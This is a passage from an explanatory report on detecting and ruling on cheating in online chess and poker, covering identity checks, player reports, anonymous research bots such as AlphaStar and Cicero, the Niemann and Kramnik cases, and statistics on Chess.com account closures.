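A document shown at registration also can't establish who is playing in a given session. In poker, "ghosting" means that a stronger player secretly advises the account's owner or takes over the account, often late in a tournament when the prizes are large. An unannounced video call or a live comparison of the player's face with the document can catch a substitute, but not someone advising the player by phone.

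A site can also identify a cheat by tracing payments. After the superuser attack, GGPoker traced funds to a cryptocurrency wallet and reported the wallet to law enforcement. It believed the money had gone to the exchange Coinbase, which it asked to restrict the account and keep its records. These steps may help recover money, but they don't prevent the loss.

All these checks require players to trust a company with sensitive information. People who lack accepted documents may be unable to play, and a leak of passports could cause more lasting harm than a lost game. Unlike a poker site, a free chess site can reasonably wait until someone wins a prize before asking for a document.

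### Bringing finalists into one room

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by holding the final in person on computers it supplies. Players then cannot install a bot or an aiming aid in advance, arbiters can search them for phones, and everyone can see who is playing. These measures address all four uses of a program, though a player could still hide a device or receive signals from a spectator. At the 2025 Esports World Cup, chess players qualified mostly through online tournaments and then met in Riyadh for the final stage.

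An in-person final doesn't protect the online qualifying rounds, because a cheat who qualifies and then loses the final still takes an honest player's place, and possibly an appearance fee. Organisers can monitor the qualifiers with cameras, keep most of the prize money for the final and invite reserves in case they disqualify someone.

A poor result in person is also weak evidence that a player cheated to get there. In Keren's simulation, one well-chosen engine move per game was worth about 140 rating points. Over ten games against equal opponents, a player who loses that advantage should score 5 points instead of 6.9. The standard deviation of a ten-game score is about 1.3 points, so roughly one honest player in 15 would fall that far short by chance alone, and nerves and travel would add to that number.

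Flying 16 finalists to one city at $1,500 each costs $24,000, not including the hall or arbiter. That may be a small part of a championship's budget, but it is far too much for a weekly event with a few thousand dollars in prizes. Some players also cannot get a visa or time off work. Poker cash games have no final, so even the largest depend on remote checks.

The cost of a measure to honest players should therefore rise only with the amount that a cheat could take from them:

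| Competition | Measures worth their cost | What honest players give up | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free casual games | Statistical screening; limits on new accounts | Some waiting time and choice of opponents | Light assistance; repeat accounts |
| Low-stakes poker | Identity documents; scans for banned tools; links between accounts | Personal data; trackers and other tools | Advice from a second device |
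| High-stakes online poker | The same checks, plus protection against screen capture, alerts for impossible luck and unannounced identity checks | Screen sharing and some privacy; perhaps the cost of a computer used only for poker | Solver advice from a second device; rare use of stolen cards |
| Weekly online chess events with prizes | Screen and device monitoring; cameras; statistical tests | Privacy at home; access for people with weak equipment | Help outside the camera's view |
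| Major championships | Monitored qualifiers; an in-person final on supplied computers, with searches | Travel time and money | Cheating in the qualifiers; hidden devices or signals |

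## Weighing players' suspicions and reports

Cameras and device scans miss some cheats, so organisers also take reports from opponents. An opponent has followed every move closely and can usually report a suspicion in a few clicks. The usefulness of these reports depends on how often opponents are right, which can't be measured in ordinary games because nobody knows for certain who cheated. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, therefore ran games in which he decided who received engine help.

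### A tournament with known cheats

Von Hippel describes two experiments he ran as a graduate student with Smerdon in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. In one, eight players rated 1700 to 2300 played each other twice online without knowing who their opponents were. Before each game, the researchers told some players they would be cheats for that round, then sent them Stockfish's top suggestions at moments the researchers judged critical. The cheats could ignore the advice, and sometimes did so to avoid detection.

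After all 56 games, players could lodge complaints against their opponents. They gained one point for a correct complaint and lost one for a false one. A player who had cheated lost 1.5 points if the opponent in that game complained. Prize money depended on the final total, so players had a reason to think before accusing anyone. If a player thinks an opponent cheated with probability $p$, a complaint gains $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half.

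Players' accusations were right 69% of the time, according to PedroPinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, which reports an interview with Smerdon. Smerdon compared this with 50% for guessing, which is the right baseline if about half of the opponents were cheating. The 69% covers only games in which a player thought an accusation was worth the risk, so it does not show how many cheaters were never accused.

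Players did not become more suspicious when an opponent used more engine moves or when the rating gap was larger. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent was cheating. Smerdon theorizes that people would rather blame someone else for a bad game.

Overestimating one's own strength would make this worse. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, a study in *Psychological Science*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players. On average, they put their ability 89 rating points above their actual ratings. By the Elo formula, a player who believes this expects about 6.3 points from ten games against equally rated opponents and will typically get 5. Someone who keeps falling short may start to wonder whether the opponents are cheating. In *Can You Catch A Chess Cheater?*, posted by smurfo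 (Smerdon's username), Chess.com's community director advises players to stop and think after a tough loss before reporting anyone.

### Judging games from outside

In Smerdon's other experiment, people judged games they had not played in. The tournament produced 112 player-games, counting each game once from each side. The researchers chose 72 of them, balanced between honest and assisted play, and showed each participant seven. Participants saw the moves, a graph of the engine's evaluation, the time spent on each move and both players' ratings, shifted at random by up to 50 points. They could also analyse the games with their own engine.

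More than 4,000 people took the test and verified their ratings, and they answered correctly about 54% of the time. Stronger players did somewhat better, but experience mattered more, and even those who had played for over ten years reached only 58%. Fabiano Caruana got three out of seven, which is little evidence of his ability at the task, since random guessing would score three or lower half the time.

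A place at the top of the leaderboard is also weak evidence of skill. Von Hippel reports that 45 of the more than 10,000 people who had tried the test by then got all seven games right. If 10,000 people answered by tossing coins, about 78 would get a perfect score. A site that recruited reviewers from such a leaderboard could easily choose people who had just guessed well.

These results are provisional. Smerdon's publication list at the University of Queensland had no paper on either experiment as of February 2026, so the percentages come from the interview. The reported number of participants also varies. Chessable, which supported the research, reported 6,769 players from 140 countries in its account of a later talk, given while the analysis was still going on. The totals may count different groups, such as everyone who started the test or only those with verified ratings.

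With 4,000 people judging seven games each, the random error due to the number of judgements is only about 0.3 percentage points, so 54% accuracy is probably a real but tiny improvement on guessing. But everyone judged games from the same eight players, who received help at a few moments. People might do much better against a cheat who copies every move. Smerdon also pointed out that judging seven unrelated games is hard because nobody can follow one player through a whole series.

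### When players do not expect an engine

Everyone in Smerdon's experiments knew that some players had help. In *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online*, Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez (2025) tested what players notice when nobody has warned them. They recruited 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500 and divided them into three groups. One group played without help, another could use an engine freely, and the third could ask the researchers up to three times per game for the engine's best move and its evaluation of the position.

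The researchers formed 12 pairs, each with one unassisted player and one player from the other groups, and each pair played two fast games. None of the players knew that there were different groups. Only one of the 12 unassisted players suspected anything, although all of them faced an opponent with access to an engine.

The assisted players were more suspicious, even though their opponents had no help. They reasoned that if they had an engine, the other player might have one too. Those with unlimited help usually stopped suspecting this once they gained an advantage or saw the opponent make a mistake. Suspicion in this experiment therefore depended more on what players knew about their own situation than on what their opponents did.

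In interviews after the games, the researchers asked players whether their opponent might have had outside help. One unassisted player then became almost certain that his opponent had. He had noticed a mixture of beautiful and ordinary moves during play, but had not thought of an engine until the question came up. Investigators should therefore ask witnesses for a full account of the game before mentioning cheating.

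Several Spanish players who felt they had played badly did not suspect their opponents, because their own mistakes seemed to explain the result. Smerdon found the opposite, most likely because his players knew there were cheaters in the tournament and earned points for naming them, while the Spanish players assumed that a university experiment would treat everyone alike. Players on a chess site today are probably closer to Smerdon's group. In his talk, he cited Vladimir Kramnik's many accusations as a sign that public accusations are becoming normal.

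The Spanish experiment also included group discussions, where participants mentioned children and Indian players who beat much higher-rated opponents as attracting suspicion. Some groups argued about a young Indian woman who had come second in a Spanish tournament from the bottom of the starting list. One participant was nearly sure she had cheated, because in one event 80% of her moves had been the engine's third choice. Another put her result down to intensive training and some luck. An accuser who counts third choices as well as first ones has more chances to find a pattern in honest play.

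A child's outdated rating can mislead opponents just as it misleads a statistical test. Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez mention that Chess.com's system automatically suspended the account of Alireza Firouzja, later one of the world's top players, when he was 11. A manual review then found that he was an exceptional talent.

Very strong players, by contrast, attract less suspicion. As one participant put it, nobody doubts a player rated 2700 who plays a perfect game. Reports are therefore likely to miss some of the cheats who do the most damage in prize events.

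### How cheating and suspicion affect play

The cheats in Smerdon's study did better in games with help, but played worse than usual on the moves they chose themselves. He thinks the prospect of help distracted them and that they felt a little guilty. Simulations like Keren's leave this out. Smerdon concludes that a few suggestions per game may be worth less to a person than in such simulations, though he accepts that cheats may improve with practice.

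The Spanish players reported similar difficulties. Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* that players with unlimited help won every game except one draw, but called the engine "addictive" and found it hard to calculate for themselves. Those limited to three questions often found the engine's move confusing, because they did not see the follow-up that justified it. One misheard a suggestion, said it looked doubtful and played it anyway. Players in this group did not think the help gave them a large advantage. But they all expected to use it much better after 200 or 300 games, so these results may not apply to a habitual cheat.

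Suspicion may also harm honest players. Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez's *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)* reported, as a preliminary finding, that suspecting an opponent was enough to make a player perform worse. The evidence came from interviews, not measurements of move quality, and their later paper does not repeat the finding. Only one unassisted player was suspicious, so the finding must rest mainly on the assisted players or on what people remembered from other games.

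Smerdon's tournament gives somewhat better evidence. Players who thought they had faced a cheat performed worse in that game and for the rest of the event, and most described feeling powerless. In the game itself, blunders may have caused the suspicion. The later games are more informative, although a player in poor form might both accuse an opponent and keep losing. If suspicion does harm play, answering a report quickly has some value even when the suspicion is wrong.

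### Research bots that played anonymously

Research groups have also run bots in online play without telling opponents which account was the bot. These trials show what players notice in normal competition.

In 2019, Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited StarCraft II players in Europe to opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified AlphaStar after its first 50 games. They noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period, then saw actions in replays that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind responded by changing accounts regularly.

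The matching game counts were weaker evidence than they seem. AlphaStar was then in the top 0.5% of about 90,000 players, or about 450 accounts. If their game counts were spread evenly over 500 values, any three accounts chosen in advance would have a 1 in 250,000 chance of matching. But 450 accounts form about 15 million groups of three, so around 60 would match by chance. The similar dates would rule out many of those, and the players already knew that a bot was somewhere on the ladder. Even so, they needed the replays to make a convincing case.

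Cicero, Meta's bot for the board game Diplomacy, had to negotiate in private with six other players before all seven moved at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its 40 games against 82 people in an online league. According to Meta AI, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and sent about 130 messages per game.

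No message during these games indicated that a player thought Cicero was a program. In a chat after one game, a player mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the remark did not lead others in the league to identify Cicero as one. Bakhtin and colleagues did not report asking opponents what they thought, so some may have had doubts they did not mention.

Some of Cicero's messages contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these errors went unnoticed because people make similar ones and because players had only five minutes per turn to negotiate. The games also hid usernames, so opponents could not easily connect odd behaviour across games.

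A long run of wins exposed DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a bot. Around New Year 2017, an account called Master played fast games against leading professionals on Asian servers and won 60 without a loss. Even a player who won 90% of such games would win 60 in a row only about once in 560 attempts. DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. AlphaStar's results alone could not have exposed it, because it won only 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking players.

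| Bot | What opponents knew | What attracted attention | What made it hard to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | They had agreed to possible matches against a bot | Equal game counts on three accounts, then replays | Limits on its speed; changes of account |
| Cicero | The site had taken part in AI research | One opponent's suspicion after a game | Short negotiations; hidden usernames |
| Master | They had no advance notice | A long winning run against professionals | An anonymous account |

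AlphaStar and Master attracted attention through their records over many games. Cicero's opponents and the people who took Smerdon's seven-game test had no such records to consult. An organiser does, so a player's vague suspicion about a single game can be a useful reason to check the opponent's other games.

### Consent to anonymous opponents

Researchers have a good reason to hide which account is a bot, because players who know may abandon their usual strategies and search for weaknesses. Blizzard gave this reason for keeping AlphaStar anonymous. But it does not justify hiding the trial itself. StarCraft II players could opt in or out at any time, and still did not know which of their matches were against AlphaStar.

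That design had drawbacks. Volunteers may differ from other players, and an announcement encourages people to hunt for the bot, as some did. Wins and losses against AlphaStar also counted towards players' ratings. Losing a rating point does a volunteer little harm, but it also affects how the volunteer ranks against people who never agreed to take part.

Cicero's opponents had less choice. The website told users in general terms that it had participated in AI research and that some game modes included bots, but it did not tell them when a particular game included one. The researchers revealed Cicero's identity to all players only at the end of the project. A Diplomacy player spends up to two hours building trust with the others, so an opponent gives a hidden bot more time and trust than in a quick game of chess. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, taking first place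 from a person.

The participants in the Spanish study, unlike Master's opponents, had agreed to take part in an experiment, but the researchers did not tell them about the engines until the discussion at the end of each session. The researchers acknowledged that research ethics normally requires openness about a study's purpose, but argued that they could not study suspicion if they announced its cause. Concealing the engines is more defensible in a two-hour session with no ranking at stake than in a public league.

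A platform that wants to run such a trial could ask for volunteers, keep the bot out of tournaments, reverse any rating changes and tell each volunteer afterwards which games were affected. It could also use the trial to check its reporting system, by comparing how often volunteers report the bot with how often they report people the platform has watched play honestly. None of the three bot trials shows how often players suspected human opponents, so they can't show how strongly a report indicates that an opponent is a bot.

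### What one report is worth

Until someone runs that trial, Smerdon's tournament gives a rough estimate. If half of the opponents were cheating and 69% of accusations were right, players accused cheaters $0.69/0.31 = 2.2$ times as often as honest opponents. A report then multiplies by 2.2 the odds that a player is cheating.

The effect depends on the base rate of cheating. The table below uses Regan's estimates, with one in 200 as a lower figure for online play. Chess.com claims in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that fewer than 1% of players cheat online. The last column adds a z-score of at least 2.5 from a statistical test. One honest player in 161 reaches that score, and the column assumes that half of all cheats do.

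| Setting | Base rate | Chance of cheating after one report | After a report and a z-score of 2.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, higher estimate | 2% | 4.3% | 79% |
| Online, lower estimate | 0.5% | 1.1% | 47% |
| In person, higher estimate | 0.02% | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| In person, lower estimate | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.8% |

Even on the highest estimate, more than 95% of players with a single report against them are honest. In a playing hall, at least 96% of players with both a report and a z-score of 2.5 are honest. An opponent's hunch is much weaker evidence than a phone found on a player, so an organiser should not treat it as the independent support that makes a score of 2.5 enough for a case.

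The last column is also optimistic, because it treats the report and the score as independent. Both may result from the same unusually good game or the same outdated rating. But some reports include observations that the arbiter can check, such as that the opponent left the board after every move. The arbiter should record these separately from any opinion about the quality of the moves.

### Using reports to choose whom to test

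The number of reports against an account is misleading without the number of games it has played. Suppose opponents report honest players in 1% of games and cheats in 2.2%. An honest player with 1,000 games will have about ten reports, while a cheat with 100 games will have about two. A site should rank accounts by the share of different opponents who report them, and compare each account with others of similar strength, because strong players force more mistakes and people who make mistakes report more. If a popular streamer reports an account and 50 viewers do the same, the site should count the 51 reports as one suspicion.

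Once reports have put a player on the list, the investigator should run the statistical test on unreported games from the same period, chosen in advance. Opponents tend to report the games in which a player looked most like an engine. Among 100 honest games, the most suspicious one has an expected z-score of about 2.5, so testing that game alone would seem to confirm a false report. The report should not change the threshold for action.

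The site also needs to test some players nobody has reported. Otherwise it will rarely check strong players their opponents trust, and it cannot learn whether reports help it find cheats. It could test 1,000 reported accounts and 1,000 randomly chosen accounts of similar strength. If the test flags 40 of the reported accounts and 20 of the others, reports help staff choose which accounts to check. If the numbers are equal, staff could stop reading the reports.

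When the test finds nothing, the site can close the report and tell the person who made it. It should not declare the suspect innocent, because Turk and Polson's simulations show that a test of move quality can easily miss light assistance. The site can keep the report on file and look again if later opponents who don't know about it also report the player.

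## Ruling on cases and estimating what is missed

Even when the evidence against a player looks strong, someone has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. Chess.com closes more than 100,000 accounts a month, and algorithms make most of those decisions. FIDE's ethics commission took almost eight months to rule on complaints against the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Ending a website membership and banning someone worldwide have different consequences, so a website and a federation can reasonably demand different amounts of proof.

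### How certain a ruling has to be

The right standard of proof depends on how much worse it is to punish an honest player than to clear a cheat. Let $A$ be the harm of punishing an honest player, $B$ the harm of clearing a cheat and $p$ the probability that the accused cheated. Punishment then does less harm on average than acquittal if

$$(1-p)A < pB \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed cheat, the organiser should be at least 90% sure that a player cheated before banning them, and at least 99% sure if it is 99 times as bad. FIDE's commission uses the standard of sports arbitration, "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require.

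A platform can defend a lower standard of proof for closing a casual account, because the player can go on playing elsewhere. But it makes far more decisions than a federation. If 1% of 130,000 monthly closures are wrong, 1,300 honest people lose their accounts each month. A federation with the same error rate and 20 cases a year would wrongly ban one person every five years on average.

| Choice | Platform closing an account | FIDE disciplinary case |
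|---|---|---|
| Basis | Terms that the player accepted on joining | The federation's ethics and disciplinary code |
| Standard of proof | Set by the platform | Comfortable satisfaction |
| Who decides | Algorithms or the platform's staff | A three-member chamber of the ethics commission |
| What the accused sees | Often little more than the outcome | The complaints and evidence, with time to reply |
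| Penalty | Loss of the account | A ban, a fine or unpaid service |
| Publicity | Usually monthly totals | A published decision with reasons and dissents |
| Appeal | Usually to the same company | An appeal chamber, then the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) |

No platform could hold a hearing for every account it closes. At ten hours of staff time per case, 130,000 closures a month would occupy about 8,000 full-time employees. But fewer than 20 of those accounts typically belong to titled players, whose careers may depend on the result, and their hearings would occupy about one employee. A platform could therefore offer titled players something close to a federation's procedure at little cost.

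FIDE's Fair Play Commission investigates cases and reports to a separate body, the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which rules on them. FIDE describes the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission as independent of its president and Management Board. This separation was important in Kramnik's case because both complainants were FIDE bodies.

Evidence must also still be available when another panel hears an appeal. In FIDE's decision *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, the chamber criticised the Management Board for relying on links to social media posts, which can be edited or deleted before an appeal. It set aside all evidence that did not meet its standard of reliability. An organiser who opens a cheating case should save the games, the engine's version and settings, and any device logs on the first day.

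### Hans Niemann and three separate questions

On 4 September 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup, an elite in-person tournament in St Louis. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, Carlsen withdrew and made statements insinuating that Niemann had cheated. The dispute that followed was about whether Niemann had cheated online, how often, and whether he had cheated in person.

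Niemann answered the first himself two days after the game. Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022) reports that he admitted using electronic devices to cheat when he was 12 and 16. He said he had never cheated while streaming and had cheated in only one prize event, when he was 12.

Chess.com then published a 72-page report on Niemann. It found that he had "likely cheated in more than 100 online chess games, including several prize money events," as Doggers wrote in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games*. The company believed he was 17 during some of those games and streaming during others. But it saw "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game, according to PC Gamer's *Chess scandal re-ignites*.

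| Question | Niemann's statement | Chess.com's report | FIDE's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online games | Cheated at 12 and 16, in unrated games apart from one event | Likely cheated in more than 100 games | Cheated in rated games |
| Online prize events | One, at 12 | Several | – |
| In-person games | Never cheated | No concrete statistical evidence | No statistical evidence |

The figure of 100 games is the company's estimate, and nobody has tested it in a hearing. Niemann's admission makes the estimate more believable than it would be for a player with no known history of cheating, but he admitted to much less.

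His online record is also weak evidence that he cheated in person. If people who have cheated online are ten times as likely as others to cheat in person, the probability would rise from one in 10,000, Regan's lower estimate for in-person play, to one in 1,000. A finding that he cheated in person would still have to rest almost entirely on other evidence.

Regan examined that evidence for FIDE. According to *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, he analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's in-person tournaments from the previous three years and found no statistical sign of cheating. This is good evidence against regular cheating but weak evidence against an isolated episode. If each of the 13 tournaments had nine games with 25 tested moves per game, the test would cover about 2,900 moves. Replacing one move per game that would not have matched the engine's choice with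 one that did would then give an expected z-score of about 4.3. The same help in only one tournament would give about 1.2, which is consistent with honest play.

FIDE's case was against Carlsen because he had made the accusation. KEYT reported that the commission called it "an in-between situation," in which a complaint can be well founded even though nobody has found the suspect guilty of cheating. The commission noted that Carlsen had called Niemann a cheater only after Niemann's confession. Schulz reported in *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* that it cleared Carlsen on three of four counts and fined him €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without justification.

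Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott, among other things. ChessArena's *Magnus Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k* reports that a federal court dismissed the suit but left some issues open, and the parties then settled out of court. No court decided whether Niemann had cheated in the disputed games or whether his accusers had defamed him.

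The lawsuit also hampered FIDE's investigation. Carlsen complained that the investigation was incomplete because Niemann had declined to provide information during the suit. In February 2023, FIDE's *Fair Play Commission on the Carlsen/Niemann Report* announced that the investigators had finished a 30-page report. The report would stay confidential until the ethics panel's ruling, which was due within six weeks. The panel did not rule until December. Confidentiality is meant to protect everyone involved, but the longer wait did not protect Niemann from Chess.com's allegations, which had been public for over a year by then.

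### The complaints against Vladimir Kramnik

Kramnik's case was about an accuser's conduct from the start. FIDE's Management Board complained in November 2025 about posts he had made on X since September 2023, and the Fair Play Commission filed its own complaint a month later. In the posts, Kramnik linked named players to results he considered suspicious. He called Chess.com's Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays," and according to the Management Board he published a list of twelve top players under a version of that label in May 2024. The Fair Play Commission named the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura, Daniel Naroditsky and David Navara as repeated targets and alleged that others were children as young as ten.

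The two complaints led to eleven charges, including bullying, psychological abuse, unjustified and reckless accusations of cheating, damage to reputations and failure to cooperate with the investigation.

The Fair Play Commission asked Regan, Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas to review Kramnik's methods, and also drew on work by Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistics professor. They found that:

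- winning streaks need very careful interpretation, and Nakamura's were consistent with normal human play;
- the streaks of Chess.com's top 50 blitz players were also normal, when Smerdon analysed them with Kramnik's own parameters;
- accuracy figures and performance ratings are unreliable as proof of cheating;
- Nakamura's and Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games contained no evidence of cheating, according to Regan's analysis.

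Long streaks are less surprising than they look because strong players play so many fast games, often against much weaker opponents. If a player wins each game with probability $p$, the expected number of streaks of at least $k$ wins in $n$ games is about

$$n(1-p)p^k$$

The factor $1-p$ appears because a new streak can start only after a game the player did not win. Someone who wins 90% of 10,000 games should have about five streaks of 50 or more wins. At a win rate of 80%, the expected number falls to 0.03. An accuser who slightly underestimates a player's chance of winning can therefore mistake a routine streak for an extremely unlikely one.

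Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him, because he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. He presumably meant results better than a player's rating predicts. That measure is more sensible but has the same weakness. In one post, he highlighted a run of 66 wins in 78 games. A player with an 80% chance of winning each game would do at least that well about one time in five, and a player with a 70% chance about once in 440. Even the smaller probability is weaker evidence than it seems if the run was chosen after seeing the results.

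More broadly, he argued that he had published accurate statistics and asked for an investigation, and had accused nobody. He called "Cheating Tuesdays" a joke about the event in general. He said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate, that several top players shared his concerns, and that some of those he named had insulted him. He also accused the experts of bias and the Fair Play Commission of exceeding its powers, and refused to answer its investigators' questions for that reason.

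### The decision of July 2026

The chamber ruled on 3 July 2026. It found Kramnik guilty on eight charges and not guilty on three:

| Outcome | Charges |
|---|---|
| Guilty, unanimous | Cyberbullying; failure to be a role model |
| Guilty, by two votes to one | Disrespect for players' dignity; harassment; psychological abuse; unjustified accusations; reckless accusations of cheating; failure to cooperate |
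| Not guilty, by two votes to one | Breach of integrity; breach of responsibility; damage to reputations |

The chamber did not declare Kramnik's method wrong. He had never fully disclosed it, so the experts had to work from fragments, and the chamber gave him the benefit of the doubt. The majority still convicted him of making unjustified accusations. They reasoned that an accuser needs adequate grounds before naming someone, and that an unvalidated method criticised by independent experts did not provide adequate grounds. Even if his figures justified a private inquiry, they did not justify casting suspicion in public, and FIDE has a confidential channel for reports. The chamber added that people who run other detection systems do not publish named players' data.

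It also rejected the argument that statistics without an explicit accusation are harmless. A reader who sees a named player beside a suspicious figure and the words "draw your own conclusions" will understand that the author is accusing the player.

The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on five of the convictions. He thought that publishing statistics was not an accusation, and that public complaints about cheating by leading players had given Kramnik reasonable grounds for suspicion. His argument has some merit for complaints about the event as a whole but less for complaints about individuals, because widespread cheating in a tournament does little to show which players cheated.

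The Fair Play Commission asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The chamber imposed a two-year worldwide ban from competition and official roles, but suspended the last 12 months on condition that Kramnik commits no further breach during a three-year probation. It also imposed 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. It interpreted the code as not allowing both a ban and a fine for the same offence.

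In alleging harm to the accused players, the Management Board cited Navara's account of sleep problems, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 68-point fall in his rating. It also cited friends of Naroditsky who described his deep distress over the allegations. The chamber found that at least one person had suffered significant psychological distress, including panic attacks and withdrawal from competition. Naroditsky died in October 2025. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without implying a cause, Kramnik denied any connection, and the chamber made no finding of one.

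The chamber criticised FIDE for acting late. The posts dated back to 2023, and the chamber thought distress over Naroditsky's death had probably prompted the complaint. Earlier action, even a formal warning, might have spared several players months of public suspicion.

Kramnik had 21 days to appeal within FIDE, for a fee of €500. RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports that he appealed both there and to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. In September he said he had sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages. No outcome of either appeal was public by 5 December, so the July ruling may not be final. CAS hears cases in private unless the parties agree otherwise, according to its *List of hearings*.

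### What Chess.com's closures count

Both cases began with a public accusation. Most cheating leads to no accusation at all, and the nearest thing to a public measure of it is the number of accounts Chess.com closes each month:

| Month | Accounts closed | Titled players among them | Share of active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 119,000 | 25 | – |
| July 2025 | 116,000 | 20 | – |
| August 2025 | 123,000 | 16 | – |
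| September 2025 | 125,000 | 24 | – |
| October 2025 | 105,000 | 18 | – |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 | – |
| December 2025 | 136,000 | 11 | 0.48% |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 | 0.52% |
| February 2026 | 130,000 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 130,000 | 18 | – |

These ten months add up to about 1.26 million accounts. The number of people is smaller, because a banned player can open another account within minutes.

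The monthly figures for titled players are too small to show whether Proctor, the monitoring program that Chess.com made compulsory for prize events in September 2025, reduced cheating. They average about 18, and even at a constant rate, chance would produce months as low as 11 and as high as 25, so the apparent sharp fall after the autumn may be chance. In December 2025, Chess.com announced that it had seen significantly fewer cases of engine use in prize events, which is encouraging but covers only the cases it detected.

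The number of closures also depends on how the site looks for cheating. Chess.com's fair-play team reported in *Fair Play Update - March 2026* that the site finds the vast majority of cheats through its own checks, and that player reports lead to thousands more closures a month. The number of reports fell by about a third between January and February, mainly because the site had changed how it generates them. A similar change to a detector could raise or lower closures without any change in cheating.

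### Why closures do not give the amount of cheating

Let $C$ be the share of accounts that a site closes, $\pi$ the share that cheat, $d$ the share of cheating accounts it closes and $f$ the share of honest accounts it closes by mistake. Then

$$C = \pi d + (1-\pi)f$$

Chess.com's *Fair Play Update - January 2026* gives $C$ as 0.52% for that month. The other three numbers are unknown, so many combinations fit:

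| Share of accounts that cheat | Cheats closed, if no honest account is | Cheats closed, if 0.1% of honest accounts are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 87% | 70% |
| 1% | 52% | 42% |
| 2% | 26% | 21% |
| 4% | 13% | 11% |

The same closure figure could come from a site that catches nearly all its cheaters or from one that misses almost nine in ten. The figure could also include many wrongful closures. If the site closed 0.1% of honest accounts, about one in five closed accounts would be honest.

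How long a cheating account stays open matters too. Suppose cheats open 130,000 new accounts a month and the site eventually closes every one. If accounts last two weeks on average, about 65,000 are active at any moment, compared with 390,000 if they last three months. The site ends up closing 130,000 accounts a month in either case, but opponents meet six times as many cheats when accounts last three months.

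Regan estimates that 1 to 2% of players cheat online (the z-score calculations used the upper end), while Chess.com's 0.52% counts accounts that it closed in one month. Subtracting the second figure from the first therefore doesn't give the share of players who cheat undetected. One person with three closed accounts counts three times in Chess.com's figure, and a cheat who escapes until March appears in March's total, not January's. Twelve months of closures at 0.5% would add up to 6%, so the same subtraction over a year would give a negative number.

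### Better ways to count the misses

A site can measure its power by planting cheats. Volunteers use an engine with permission, on a schedule that the fair-play staff don't know, against opponents who have agreed to a trial. If the site catches 30 of 100, its power is about 30%, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. If it also found 600 real cheats in the same pool, the true number would be about $600/0.30 = 2{,}000$, with a range of 1,500 to 2,900.

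Testing detection with volunteers works only if they cheat as real cheats do. Smerdon's players had little practice and sometimes ignored the engine, and a determined cheat may be more skilful. The site should have volunteers cheat with several levels of engine help and report its detection rate at each level, because a single average would mostly reflect the mix of volunteers.

Sites can also look for missed cheats by running improved detectors on old games. A site could randomly select 10,000 accounts it left open a year ago and run its newest test on their games from that time. If the test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and flags 40 accounts, probably about ten are honest and 30 are cheats the site missed. The estimate is therefore that at least 0.3% of the accounts left open belonged to cheats, since the new test will also miss some.

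With two detection methods, a site can also estimate how many cheats escape both. Suppose a test of move quality finds 200 cheats in a group, device monitoring finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The move test therefore caught 60 of the 150 cheats found by device monitoring, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all the cheats in the group, the group contains $200/0.40 = 500$ cheats. The two methods together found 290, so 210 escaped. The true number is probably higher, because cheats who are careful enough to evade one method are more likely to evade the other.

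Confessions show how people cheated, which no detector can establish with certainty. But most come from players who have already been caught, and those players may admit only to what the site can prove. Niemann's account and Chess.com's differ widely, whichever is closer to the truth. If a site offers a new account in return for a confession, an innocent player may also confess just to play again.

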